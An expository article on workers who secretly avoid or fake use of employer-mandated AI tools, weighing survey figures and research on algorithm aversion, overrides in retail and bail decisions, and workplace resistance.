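# Covert non-use of mandated AI tools and what it reveals about system safety

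## What covert non-use is and how common it appears to be

Covert non-use means not using a system that an employer or commander requires, or using it without letting it affect the work, and hiding this or not reporting it. A manager at a technology start-up described doing this in *Welcome To The Resistance*, a collection of anonymous interviews by Aftermath, a video-games website that openly opposes AI mandates. The start-up pressed its staff to use AI and tracked their usage on internal dashboards, but nobody checked what they were making with it. The manager met the tracking by feeding the AI long, rambling prompts, including requests for bad book reports, and did all the real work without it. The company named the manager an "AI Champion", with company-wide recognition and a cash prize.

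Some people see such behaviour as a breach of rules that management should correct. Others see it as self-protection or protest by workers who fear for their jobs or object to the technology. It may also be a safety signal, an observation that raises the probability of a hazard enough to justify an investigation, because people who work with a system every day are well placed to notice when it goes wrong. The start-up manager's story offers little support for this last interpretation, since the manager mentioned no fault in the tool. A software technician who spoke to Aftermath did mention one. The technician's bosses often end their instructions with "run it through Gemini", Google's AI model, and on one task they wanted AI to add up figures from client websites. The technician pasted the figures into Excel instead, found this faster and "way more accurate", and habitually keeps such workarounds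 from the bosses.

### Four forms

A mandate is an employer's or commander's requirement to use a particular system, whether or not a penalty is stated. Some employers now require workers to use a set number of tokens (the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects many employees in a division of 10,000 to enter at least one AI prompt on 75% of working days, according to Going Concern's *KPMGers Are Maliciously Complying With The Firm's AI Usage Requirements*. Elsewhere the mandate is just a line in employees' yearly objectives.

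The simplest way to avoid using a mandated AI tool is to do the work by hand. A marketing writer told Aftermath that they keep their to-do list in a paper notebook, while their boss believes they use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to manage it.

Other workers open the tool and ignore it. Management at one games studio imposed an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, on a team whose old tool did the same job in a fraction of the time. Someone discovered that the agent would return them to the old tool on request. Workers shared the trick by telephone because their employer tracks keystrokes and has AI agents monitor video calls. A hospital doctor does much the same thing by clicking past an unread alert from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient.

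The technician used a spreadsheet as a substitute, but a substitute can also be another AI tool. Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without the organisation's approval. It is part of shadow IT, an older and wider category that covers unapproved software of any kind. An employee who drops the company chatbot for a better one on a personal account may be very keen on AI.

Faked use is activity that a worker produces only to make the record show the required use. An employee of a luxury-goods company asks ChatGPT random gardening questions after each message saying that their token spend is too low. Someone in a utility company's IT department learned that the employer counts prompts but does not collect their text, and now asks Microsoft's Copilot about the weather. A KPMG employee told Going Concern that many colleagues type random questions to meet the daily quota. Amazon staff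 have automated busywork to raise their usage figures, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TechFinitive's *Amazon employees automate busywork to pretend they're using AI*.

Somebody who fakes use still has to get the job done, so faking usually accompanies one of the other forms. It also distorts an employer's usage figures the most, because work done by hand without faking leaves a gap that a manager could notice. KPMG reports that more than 90% of its US employees use AI weekly, but that figure doesn't show how many of them asked only one stray question.

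Covert non-use differs from open refusal in that it is concealed. A senior artist in the games industry, for example, refuses openly, having told the studio "at every step" that AI is out of the question and why. An override, in which a user rejects a system's recommendation or alert, is not covert either, because the decision is recorded, as when a doctor dismisses a drug warning and the software stores the dismissal. Some cases are harder to classify. A cybersecurity worker gives management AI-written reports with every error left in, to make a point. This is hostile, but it counts as use because the tool shapes the work. A team lead at a cloud-computing company, with the agreement of more senior managers, will give full marks on the yearly AI objective even to staff who falsely claim to have used AI. Non-use there is widely known within the department and hidden only from the company's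 top management.

### Disuse, workarounds and work as done

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on older automation. In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished use from misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (neglecting or underusing it) and abuse (automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result). They traced much disuse to false alarms. When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If one case in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 99% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of sound cases, only about one alarm in eleven is real, and operators learn to ignore the alarms. Disuse may or may not be justified. The term also covers people who openly say they have switched the machine off, so evidence of disuse is not necessarily evidence of covert non-use.

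In *Theory of Workarounds*, Steven Alter (2014) studied how people change a system of work to get past obstacles to their goals. Alter included cases where the obstacle is management's own expectations or the goal is personal. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of safety. In this sense, a workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed procedure to reach the goal the procedure was meant to serve. The technician's spreadsheet qualifies because it got the client figures added up, but the start-up manager's book reports do not qualify.

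Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel also distinguish work as planners imagine it from work as people do it. The two always differ somewhat, because no procedure covers every case and staff have to work out the rest themselves. Covert non-use widens the difference and hides it. Managers may then drop another check because they wrongly believe that a tool is screening every document.

### What the surveys counted

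Stories like these cannot show how common the behaviour is. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Less Is More* about press reports of workers gaming AI targets, before turning to one medical-device company's query quota. The remaining evidence comes from surveys, and most of their sponsors have something to sell. The most widely quoted numbers come from *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), a press release from WalkMe, whose software guides employees through other software. Writer (2026), which sells AI agents to businesses, ran its survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In *AI Productivity Statistics*, the recruitment firm Howdy.com offers to find employers "AI-enabled talent". Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, asked the most direct questions, reported in *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at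 Work (2026 Survey)* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkMe | 2,050 office and hybrid workers in 14 countries, at organisations with 1,000 or more employees, early 2026 | Skipped AI and did a task by hand at least once in the previous 30 days | 54% |
| WalkMe | The same workers | Had not used AI at all | 33% |
| Writer | 1,200 employees in the US and Europe who already use generative AI at work, December 2025 to January 2026 | "Sabotaging" their company's AI strategy | 29% |
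| Omni Calculator | 918 employed US adults, June 2026 | Ever avoided or refused AI for a work task without telling their manager or team | 26% |
| Omni Calculator | The same adults | Ever told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had really done themselves | 10% |
| Howdy.com | 1,047 full-time workers who say they use AI, June 2025 | Sometimes pretend to use AI | 16% |

The two figures in the table concern only the workers in WalkMe's survey, which is usually described as covering 3,750 people but included 1,700 senior leaders. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, combined the 54% and the 33% and concluded that roughly eight in ten enterprise workers are avoiding or actively rejecting AI. The two figures add up to 87%, and it is hard to say what that would be a percentage of. The 54% also includes people who use AI every day but gave up on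 it for one task in a month, which is not refusal.

WalkMe's full report, *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), casts further doubt on the headline. It says that more than half of workers abandon their "enterprise tools" at least once a month, a phrase that covers all sorts of workplace software. The 54% figure appears in the text only for workers who use eight or more applications, and the report doesn't include a questionnaire that would settle which version is right. The press release sums up the findings as "outright rejection", but the full report says that the third of workers who have not used AI are "not resisting" and "haven't been reached".

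Another problem with Writer's 29% is that it uses the word "sabotage" broadly. The company's examples are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. The first two are shadow AI, which means workers are using more AI than the employer would like. Writer's 2026 announcement does not break down the total, but the previous year's survey of 800 employees and 800 executives gives some idea. In that survey, 31% of employees admitted to sabotage, and according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025), the most common forms were putting company information into an unapproved tool (27%) and using tools the employer does not permit (20%). Only about one in ten reported what "sabotage" usually suggests, such as refusing the tools, deliberately producing poor work or tampering with performance metrics.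 Writer also surveyed only employees who already use generative AI, so its sample excludes the people who make up WalkMe's 33%.

Omni Calculator asked directly about concealment, and its 26% figure is the closest available measure of covert non-use. Most of that group had hidden their non-use more than once (13% of all respondents a few times and 9% regularly). But hardly any of them were defying a mandate, because only 4% of the 918 respondents, about 37 people, said that their workplace requires AI. Omni Calculator did not publish a separate rate for those 37, and a result of 26% in a group that small would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

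In the same survey, respondents reported nearly the same act at different rates depending on how the question was worded. When Omni Calculator gave them a list of ways to push back against AI, 4% selected saying they had used AI when they had not. When asked separately whether they had ever told someone at work that AI did a task they had done themselves, 10% said yes. Covert avoidance is also common among senior leaders, the rank most likely to use AI daily. Among them, 49% use it daily and 40% have secretly avoided it at least once.

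Figures on pretending need similar care. Howdy.com's 16%, often rounded to one in six, describes people who do use AI but sometimes claim to use it when they don't. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a newer survey of 1,000 US workers by the workforce-analytics firm Visier, which puts the share who exaggerate their AI "usage or expertise" at 48%. Visier's head of research said, in line with the anecdotes, that exaggeration is more likely where employers have set mandates. But the 48% combines two different acts, boasting about one's skill and faking a usage record. Of these two acts, WalkMe's summer survey of 2,037 working US adults measured only boasting. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.3% of them admitted to feigning knowledge of AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. In the same survey, 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as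 their own, which is covert use.

### The reasons workers give

The largest set of answers about why employees don't use AI comes from a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. The survey was not designed to measure concealment, so the answers describe non-use in general. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that, among employees who never use AI although their organisation makes it available, 46% prefer to keep working the way they do now, 43% worry about data privacy, security or compliance, 43% are ethically opposed to AI and 39% do not believe it can help with their work. Infrequent users also give the first two reasons fairly often (36% and 38%), but they are much less likely to be ethically opposed (25%) or to doubt that AI can help with their work (22%).

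Among Omni Calculator's respondents, the most common reason for not using AI was pride in doing the work themselves (39%), followed by distrust of AI's accuracy (33%) and the time it takes to fix the output (29%). In their own words, many said they wanted their messages to sound like them. Some mentioned past errors in specialised work, and some would not put a client's confidential data into the tool. WalkMe's workers complained more about how AI fits into their work, with 37% skipping it because it breaks their workflow and means moving data by hand. Of Writer's self-described saboteurs, 30% feared that AI would take their job, 28% cited security risks and 26% thought it diminished their value or creativity, according to Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*. Another 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. Fear of punishment for refusing seems weaker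 than one might expect. Only 27% of employees in Writer's survey think they could lose their job over it, although 60% of the executives plan such layoffs, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*.

Motives can't be reliably ranked across surveys because respondents could often give several reasons and the lists of reasons differ. Every list includes complaints about accuracy or security, which might point to a hazard, but also motives unrelated to whether the system works. The number of people who avoid a tool therefore doesn't show how many have found something wrong with it.

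### How common it is

Quiet avoidance of AI at work is probably common. In the one survey that asked about it directly, about a quarter of American workers admitted to it, and roughly one in eleven did it regularly. Faked use looks rarer, at 4% to 16% depending on the question and who was asked. Both behaviours are common among people who also use AI, which suggests that workers are more likely deciding task by task than refusing AI altogether. These surveys don't support the claim that eight in ten reject the technology.

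These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Workers who hide something from an employer may also hide it from a pollster, while loose categories such as "sabotage" inflate the numbers. The most important figure for judging mandates is the share of workers actually required to use a system who secretly avoid it, and that figure is unknown. None of the surveys gives separate figures for hospital wards, child-protection offices or military units, where the consequences of bypassing a system can be much more serious than a wasted software licence.

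## The view that non-use is a breach to be corrected

Many managers think a worker who quietly avoids a required system is breaking a reasonable rule, whatever the motive. In Korn Ferry's *Workplace AI* (2026), an article by a firm that advises companies on their staff, one consultant calls resistance to new technology "often misguided and ineffective". Another considers "silent resistance" as dangerous as active sabotage, and perhaps more so because it is harder to root out. Korn Ferry is mainly worried about companies that have staked their future on AI, but the case for enforcement is stronger when the tool is meant to prevent accidents.

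### Why private exceptions can be dangerous

Suppose that one prescription in 100 contains a dangerous error and that doctors catch 98% of these errors unaided. One prescription in 5,000 then goes out with a dangerous error. If software catches nine in ten of the errors that doctors miss, the rate falls to one in 50,000. A doctor who writes 20 prescriptions each working day and ignores the software will let through about one dangerous error a year instead of one a decade. For the rest of the year the doctor sees only needless alerts, and so reasonably but wrongly concludes that the software adds nothing. The doctor's own experience will hardly ever correct this mistake, which gives employers a good reason not to let each doctor decide whether to use the software.

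Colleagues may also drop their own checks, as a pharmacist might stop looking for drug interactions that the software is supposed to catch. Military cases can be worse. The US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017 while its crew was steering in a mode that bypassed some of the system's safeguards.

Concealment adds a separate harm. When someone openly overrides a tool, the employer can look up the case and find out who was right. When staff secretly ignore the output and do the job by hand, the employer credits the tool with their good work and may then extend it to another department, where nobody corrects its mistakes. This objection holds even if the worker is right about the tool, because hiding a real fault leaves everyone else exposed to it. Workers could object openly instead, although the threat of punishment may be why they don't.

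### Algorithm aversion

The case for enforcement also rests on evidence that people are poor judges of algorithms. By 2015, psychologists had known for decades that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than experts, by an average of 10% in one review of 136 studies. The classic experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why people still preferred human forecasts.

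In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant later did compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts. One group first practiced on 15 cases and saw how its own forecasts turned out, a second group saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more cases, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Four more experiments brought the total to 2,367 people. These varied the pay, switched the task to ranking US states by airline passengers, or replaced the participant's own forecasts with another person's.

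Human forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model outperform the human, and even they tended to turn it down, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference among them was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

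This is good evidence of a bias, but the model wasn't very good. Its admissions forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and in the first experiment choosing it was worth $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own forecasts. The participants also had no information that the model lacked. A nurse or caseworker who has used a system for months often has information the system lacks, and the experiments cannot show whether that person's distrust is a bias.

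Later findings are more mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, although earlier studies had shown them trusting friends over software to recommend books, films and jokes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. In Kawaguchi's field experiment at a vending-machine business, workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account.

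Aversion also has social causes. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that imagining situations in which using AI was the norm weakened people's aversion but did not reverse it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork sorted images with the help of AI recommendations, while a personnel specialist judged who might earn a better-paid contract. Freelancers relied less on the AI, and did worse work, when the specialist could see how much they relied on it. They were avoiding a useful tool for the sake of appearances. An employer could correct that, but probably not with more monitoring, since being observed is what made the freelancers rely on the AI less.

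### What happened when a company forced the issue

If people underrate a tool because they have barely used it, a period of compulsory use might change their minds. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues tested this at a large online education company in China. Its sales staff booked trial lessons for prospective pupils, and could either pick a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose. Before the experiment, they used the algorithm for only about a fifth of prospects, and tended to save it for those unlikely to buy. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, co-author Jiankun Sun describes a vicious circle in which the algorithm gets the unpromising cases, so its results look poor, which confirms the staff's low opinion of it.

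From 30 May to 19 June 2019, the company required 59 sales workers to book only through the algorithm and 53 to book only by hand, and let another 59 choose. It removed the list of teachers from the algorithm-only group's screens, which made covert non-use impossible.

Forced use made no measurable difference to sales. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of trial lessons leading to a purchase by 0.28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. But according to *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, an account from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, the algorithm did about as well as the staff and spared them much of the manual work. Thirty of the 171 workers left the company during the experiment, at similar rates in all three groups, so compulsion probably wasn't the reason.

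In the following month, when workers could choose again, those who had been through the compulsory period used the algorithm for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings than they otherwise would have. This was a large increase from a starting point of 21%, but they still made well over half of their bookings by hand. They also used the algorithm more for promising prospects.

Workers also varied widely around the average. Among the 47 workers Cao and colleagues could track, one cut their use by 42 points and another raised it by 85. Seniority, earlier use and earlier sales had no detectable influence on who kept using the algorithm. The workers whose sales rate improved most during the three weeks were the most likely to keep using it, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that workers were learning about its performance and not just forming a habit.

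They may not have learned the right lesson, though. Workers' sales rates changed about as much, and varied about as widely, in the group that was free to choose, so most of the variation probably had little to do with the algorithm. Some of its new supporters may have credited it for a few weeks of good luck.

The experiment shows that a short mandate can improve people's opinion of a decent tool, but not what a mandate does when staff are right to avoid the tool. Sun recommends compulsory use for "more important, high-stakes tasks", but the worst outcome at this company was a lost sale. A three-week trial of an unproven tool on patients would carry greater risks. Xinyu Cao, the lead author, warns that pressure without a clear explanation may increase resistance.

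### Overrides in shops and courtrooms

Studies of overrides concern open disagreement, so they provide little evidence about concealment. They do show how often people are right when they reject a tool's advice, and on average the results favour the tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Software flagged products that shops should stop stocking, and merchants could overrule it. For each flagged product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of shops and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

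Sales forecasters do somewhat better. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large.

The best-known judicial example is Kentucky, which made a risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions but left judges free to reject its recommendation. *Roadblock to Reform*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society, found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. Following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points, to 100%, so the gap measures how far judges departed from the tool, not how much good compliance would have done. The Intercept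 (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges face neither oversight nor penalties for ignoring the scores. Judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black, which is a serious argument against unchecked discretion.

Judges don't always ignore these tools. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that leniency is less risky for a judge who can point to a recommendation if the defendant goes on to offend.

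*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did. Defendants who came before the first group reoffended no more often, and racial disparities in their detention were smaller.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and an algorithm predicted misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. Judges who release more people will see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done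 if released by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had made their overrides at random.

These tools are all older statistical software. Today's AI models are far more capable, so following the tool may now be the better choice more often, and a worker who gave up on a chatbot two years ago is judging a product that has since changed. A University of Hong Kong teaching case (HKU, 2026) describes a medical-device company where AI cut the preparation of market research from days to minutes and helped to raise the response rate to sales emails from 30% to 55%. Most employees were still inactive users before management stepped in. But the company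 had designed the tool for these jobs, so the results don't establish that it would help everywhere else.

### Sanctions in 2026

Some employers now penalize non-use. *Adoption fails when AI doesn't keep humans in the loop* (Margerison, 2026) reports that Accenture, the consulting firm, monitors how often staff use AI and will count this in decisions about senior promotions. In Writer's survey of 1,200 executives, 77% said that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI won't be considered for promotion or leadership roles. In addition, 60% plan to lay off employees who "can't or won't" use AI, a category that combines people who refuse with people who need training. Writer's headline wrongly presents this figure as 60% of companies rather than 60% of executives.

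Discipline is easier to justify when workers know the rule. In *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 78% of executives in WalkMe's survey want to discipline the use of unapproved AI tools. Yet only 21% of workers recall receiving a warning about AI policy, and 34% don't know which tools their employer has approved. As an alternative to discipline, ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* suggests bonuses for responsible use and incentives to report bias, false output or data leaks. Rewards tied to usage alone can fail too. Gong and colleagues found that targets set too high produced minimal compliance.

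The safety argument does little to justify many of these sanctions. Three quarters of the executives in Writer's survey said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for guidance, and 48% felt AI adoption had been a massive disappointment. An office worker who skips a chatbot under such a strategy may well be disobeying an instruction, but has probably not removed a safeguard that anyone relies on.

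### When the average gain hides a failure

Even a tool that helps on average can do harm in particular places. Suppose a hospital group requires the same software in ten clinics. In each of nine clinics, it prevents ten errors a year. In the tenth, whose patients differ from those in the data used to build it, it causes 30. The group has 60 fewer errors a year overall, so a manager who looks only at the total will want every clinic to comply. If staff in the tenth clinic quietly stop using the software, the reduction will rise to 90. The manager may then conclude that the software works better than expected and install it in another clinic like the tenth.

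Something like this happened in the car-parts experiment. The merchants' overrides lost money overall, but they increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. New products have a short sales history, so the merchants may have known things about them that were not in the software's data. A ban on overrides would have raised total profit, but the retailer could have done better by banning them only for older products.

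The cases in which people bypass a tool are also unlikely to be a random sample. If staff avoid it mainly where it performs badly, its average performance across all cases will overstate the gain from forcing them to use it. The tool should be compared with the person in the cases where their decisions differ. The retail and bail studies come close to that comparison, and the tool still does better on average, which is the best evidence for enforcement. But neither study covered workers who hid their non-use, and people who take that risk may have better or worse reasons than those who can override the tool freely.

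In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. An employer that disciplined people for frequent overrides would therefore have punished both groups alike. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues could tell the two groups apart only because the courts had recorded each decision and what the released defendants did next, and covert non-use leaves no such record.

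## The view that non-use is self-protection or protest

Sociologists who study new technology at work have mostly been more interested in what workers are trying to protect than in whether they break a rule. A required system may threaten a worker's job, a skill that took years to learn, or the freedom to decide a case on its merits. It may also offend the worker's conscience, or make the worker look lazy or incompetent. Avoiding it is then a form of self-defence, and workers do it quietly because refusing openly is risky. A worker at a large games studio told Aftermath that heated arguments at some "AI vision" meetings got at least one person fired and earned a few others a talking-to from human resources.

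If this view is right, covert non-use may reveal little about whether a tool works. Someone who fears replacement has as much reason to avoid an excellent tool as a poor one, and perhaps more. Suppose a fifth of staff would avoid any new tool to protect their jobs. Finding that a fifth avoid a particular tool is then no evidence that it is faulty, but if half avoid it, something else must explain the difference.

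### Control and resistance

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several disciplines on algorithms in the workplace. It draws on labour process theory, which holds that employers continually seek more value from the labour they pay for, while workers resist to preserve their autonomy and dignity. Employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. The paper argues that algorithms give employers two more ways to do each of these. Employers can direct workers by restricting their choices or recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

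The same software often does several of these jobs. A program that recommends a decision can also record each time the worker rejects its advice, and a manager can later use that record against the worker. A worker may therefore want to avoid the program even if they have no objection to its recommendations.

Some of the resistance that Kellogg and colleagues describe is open, such as lawsuits and online organising, but much of it is quieter. Fashion buyers adapted an algorithm's recommendations to fit their own experience. Staff at a sales company never learned the rules of a game that their employer had designed to motivate them, and Uber drivers logged off to avoid long trips. Such resistance isn't unique to algorithms, since office workers were complying with rules just for show long before. But warehouse workers whose handheld scanners direct their route minute by minute find it extremely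 difficult to resist, so full compliance doesn't show that they think the scanners are any good.

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any avoidance as a defence of autonomy, including avoidance of a tool that gives wrong answers. The review also collects examples of resistance without measuring how often the issue was control rather than quality.

### Newsrooms, courts and police

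Angèle Christin, who co-wrote the review, had earlier compared two very different fields, journalism and criminal justice, in *Algorithms in practice* (2017). According to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin spent time in three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York from 2011 to 2015. From 2015 Christin also studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defence attorneys, probation officers and others. The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading each article and for how long. The courts had risk assessment tools like those in the bail studies.

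In both settings, managers described their organisations as data-driven, while many staff limited the software's effect on their work. Some ignored it, which Christin calls foot-dragging. Others gamed it by choosing inputs to get the score they wanted, or openly criticised its data and methods.

People in two of the interviews gave different reasons for ignoring their software. A writer who avoided the traffic figures found them "kind of stressful", which is not a complaint about their accuracy. A former prosecutor preferred to look at a defendant's actual behaviour because a risk tool's output "is only as good as the input", and the input was controversial. That complaint is about the tool, and an investigator could check it. An observer who saw only that both people ignored their software could not have told their reasons apart.

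Editors encouraged writers to follow the traffic figures, and court staff could generally ignore risk scores without consequences, so most of this behavior was not covert non-use of a mandated system. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court. The police department is a closer parallel because officers were under more direct pressure to use predictive software. In both places, people resented the technology because they feared it would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. They responded with foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", which means blocking the collection of data or producing so much that it obscures what they are doing. Faked use closely resembles data obfuscation.

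Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software leaves officials with discretion but moves it to parts of the organisation where fewer people can see it and hold anyone to account. Supporters of enforcement similarly worry about decisions staff make in secret.

The same fears may not explain every case in which officials ignore an algorithm. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of that research, describes the sociological explanation but cautions that only studying the particular setting can show whether it applies there.

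### The sales staff who pretended

Pretending to use a system can be a poor way to protect a job. *Make Way for the Algorithms*, by Stella Pachidi, Hans Berends, Samer Faraj and Marleen Huysman, reports a two-year field study of the sales department at a large telecoms company. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the company had 100 account managers who sold to other businesses. They knew their customers through frequent lunches and sporting events, and kept track of the customers' family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who knew little about selling, to find sales opportunities by applying algorithms to historical data.

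The account managers pretended to use the algorithms instead of rebelling. They largely carried on as before and hoped that the fashion would pass. The data scientists also had a reason to keep up the pretence, because it gave them something to report. They hid how little the account managers used the new methods and told management that the project was a great success. Their reports encouraged more pretence. Management introduced the technology fully and eventually made the account managers redundant.

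*Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the same department, describes a clash over what counts as knowledge, as well as the jobs at stake. The account managers trusted personal contact, and the analysts trusted models. The account managers may have been right that the models missed something important about customers, but their own behaviour made this impossible to establish. Management never saw what happened when staff really relied on the algorithms, so it could not soundly compare the two methods. The employer gave the tool credit for work done by hand, as the enforcers fear, and this harmed the workers themselves.

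The study covers one company, and the technology was older than today's AI. Pachidi says that the workers harmed themselves by pretending, but nobody knows what would have happened if they had objected openly. Management might have listened, or it might have replaced them sooner. The study supports the claim that faked use can mislead an employer more strongly than the claim that honesty would have saved anybody's job.

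### When using AI damages a reputation

A worker may also avoid AI because using it looks bad. David Almog tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, where Upwork freelancers relied less on AI when a personnel specialist could see how much they used it. The job paid $10 and took about half an hour, with a chance to repeat it for $20. In each of 50 rounds, a freelancer looked at a blurred picture and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". The AI then recommended a category, and if it differed from the freelancer's choice, the freelancer could switch to it or keep the original.

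Switching was usually a good idea, because the freelancers were right about 55% of the time on their own and Almog had told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Even so, visibility reduced how often they switched, from 30.5% of pictures to 26.2%, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

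Almog explains the loss with a simple model. A freelancer who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If the evaluator penalizes switching, this threshold falls by the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy. To estimate such a penalty, Almog had rehired freelancers score one another, with pay that depended on choosing an accurate partner. The freelancers deducted about 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. A freelancer who expected that penalty would switch only when less than 49% sure, and would often keep an answer that was less likely to be right than the AI's.

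The freelancers mainly worried about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. When Almog let them choose a strength for their public feedback to emphasise, 11.9% of those whose AI use was private chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 25.8% of those told the feedback would also reveal whether they used AI more than average. Assuring them that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference to their use of AI. Some said this only raised the expectations they had to meet.

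The extra refusals were indiscriminate, which matters to anyone hoping to learn about a tool's faults from them. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by freelancers whose choices were private. Their average gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, close to the 20.3 points gained by freelancers whose choices were visible. Concern about image had made people reject more of the AI's advice without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

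However, concern about image explains only part of the avoidance. When the AI disagreed with them, freelancers kept their own answer 36% of the time even if the specialist would never know, and about 44% of the time when the specialist would know. Most of the refusals must therefore have had another cause. The experiment also had no mandate, so nobody gained approval merely by using the AI.

Experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, suggest that the fear of looking bad is realistic. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that supervisors, who knew whether an employee had used AI, had to decide whether to trust the employee's report. They did not base the decision on the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared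 with 24% for those who had. Tangermann adds that this hurts AI users' chances of promotion, which is plausible, but these figures are for trust in a report, not promotion decisions.

The penalty may be much smaller where AI is compulsory. Tangermann writes that it persists even in workplaces that encourage AI. But according to Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר*, a Hebrew-language article on the science website Hayadan, it persists where the employer permits AI, while explicit encouragement weakens it until it is no longer statistically significant. That doesn't prove the penalty disappears, but it makes the gap between 68% and 24% a poor estimate of what a worker under a mandate would face.

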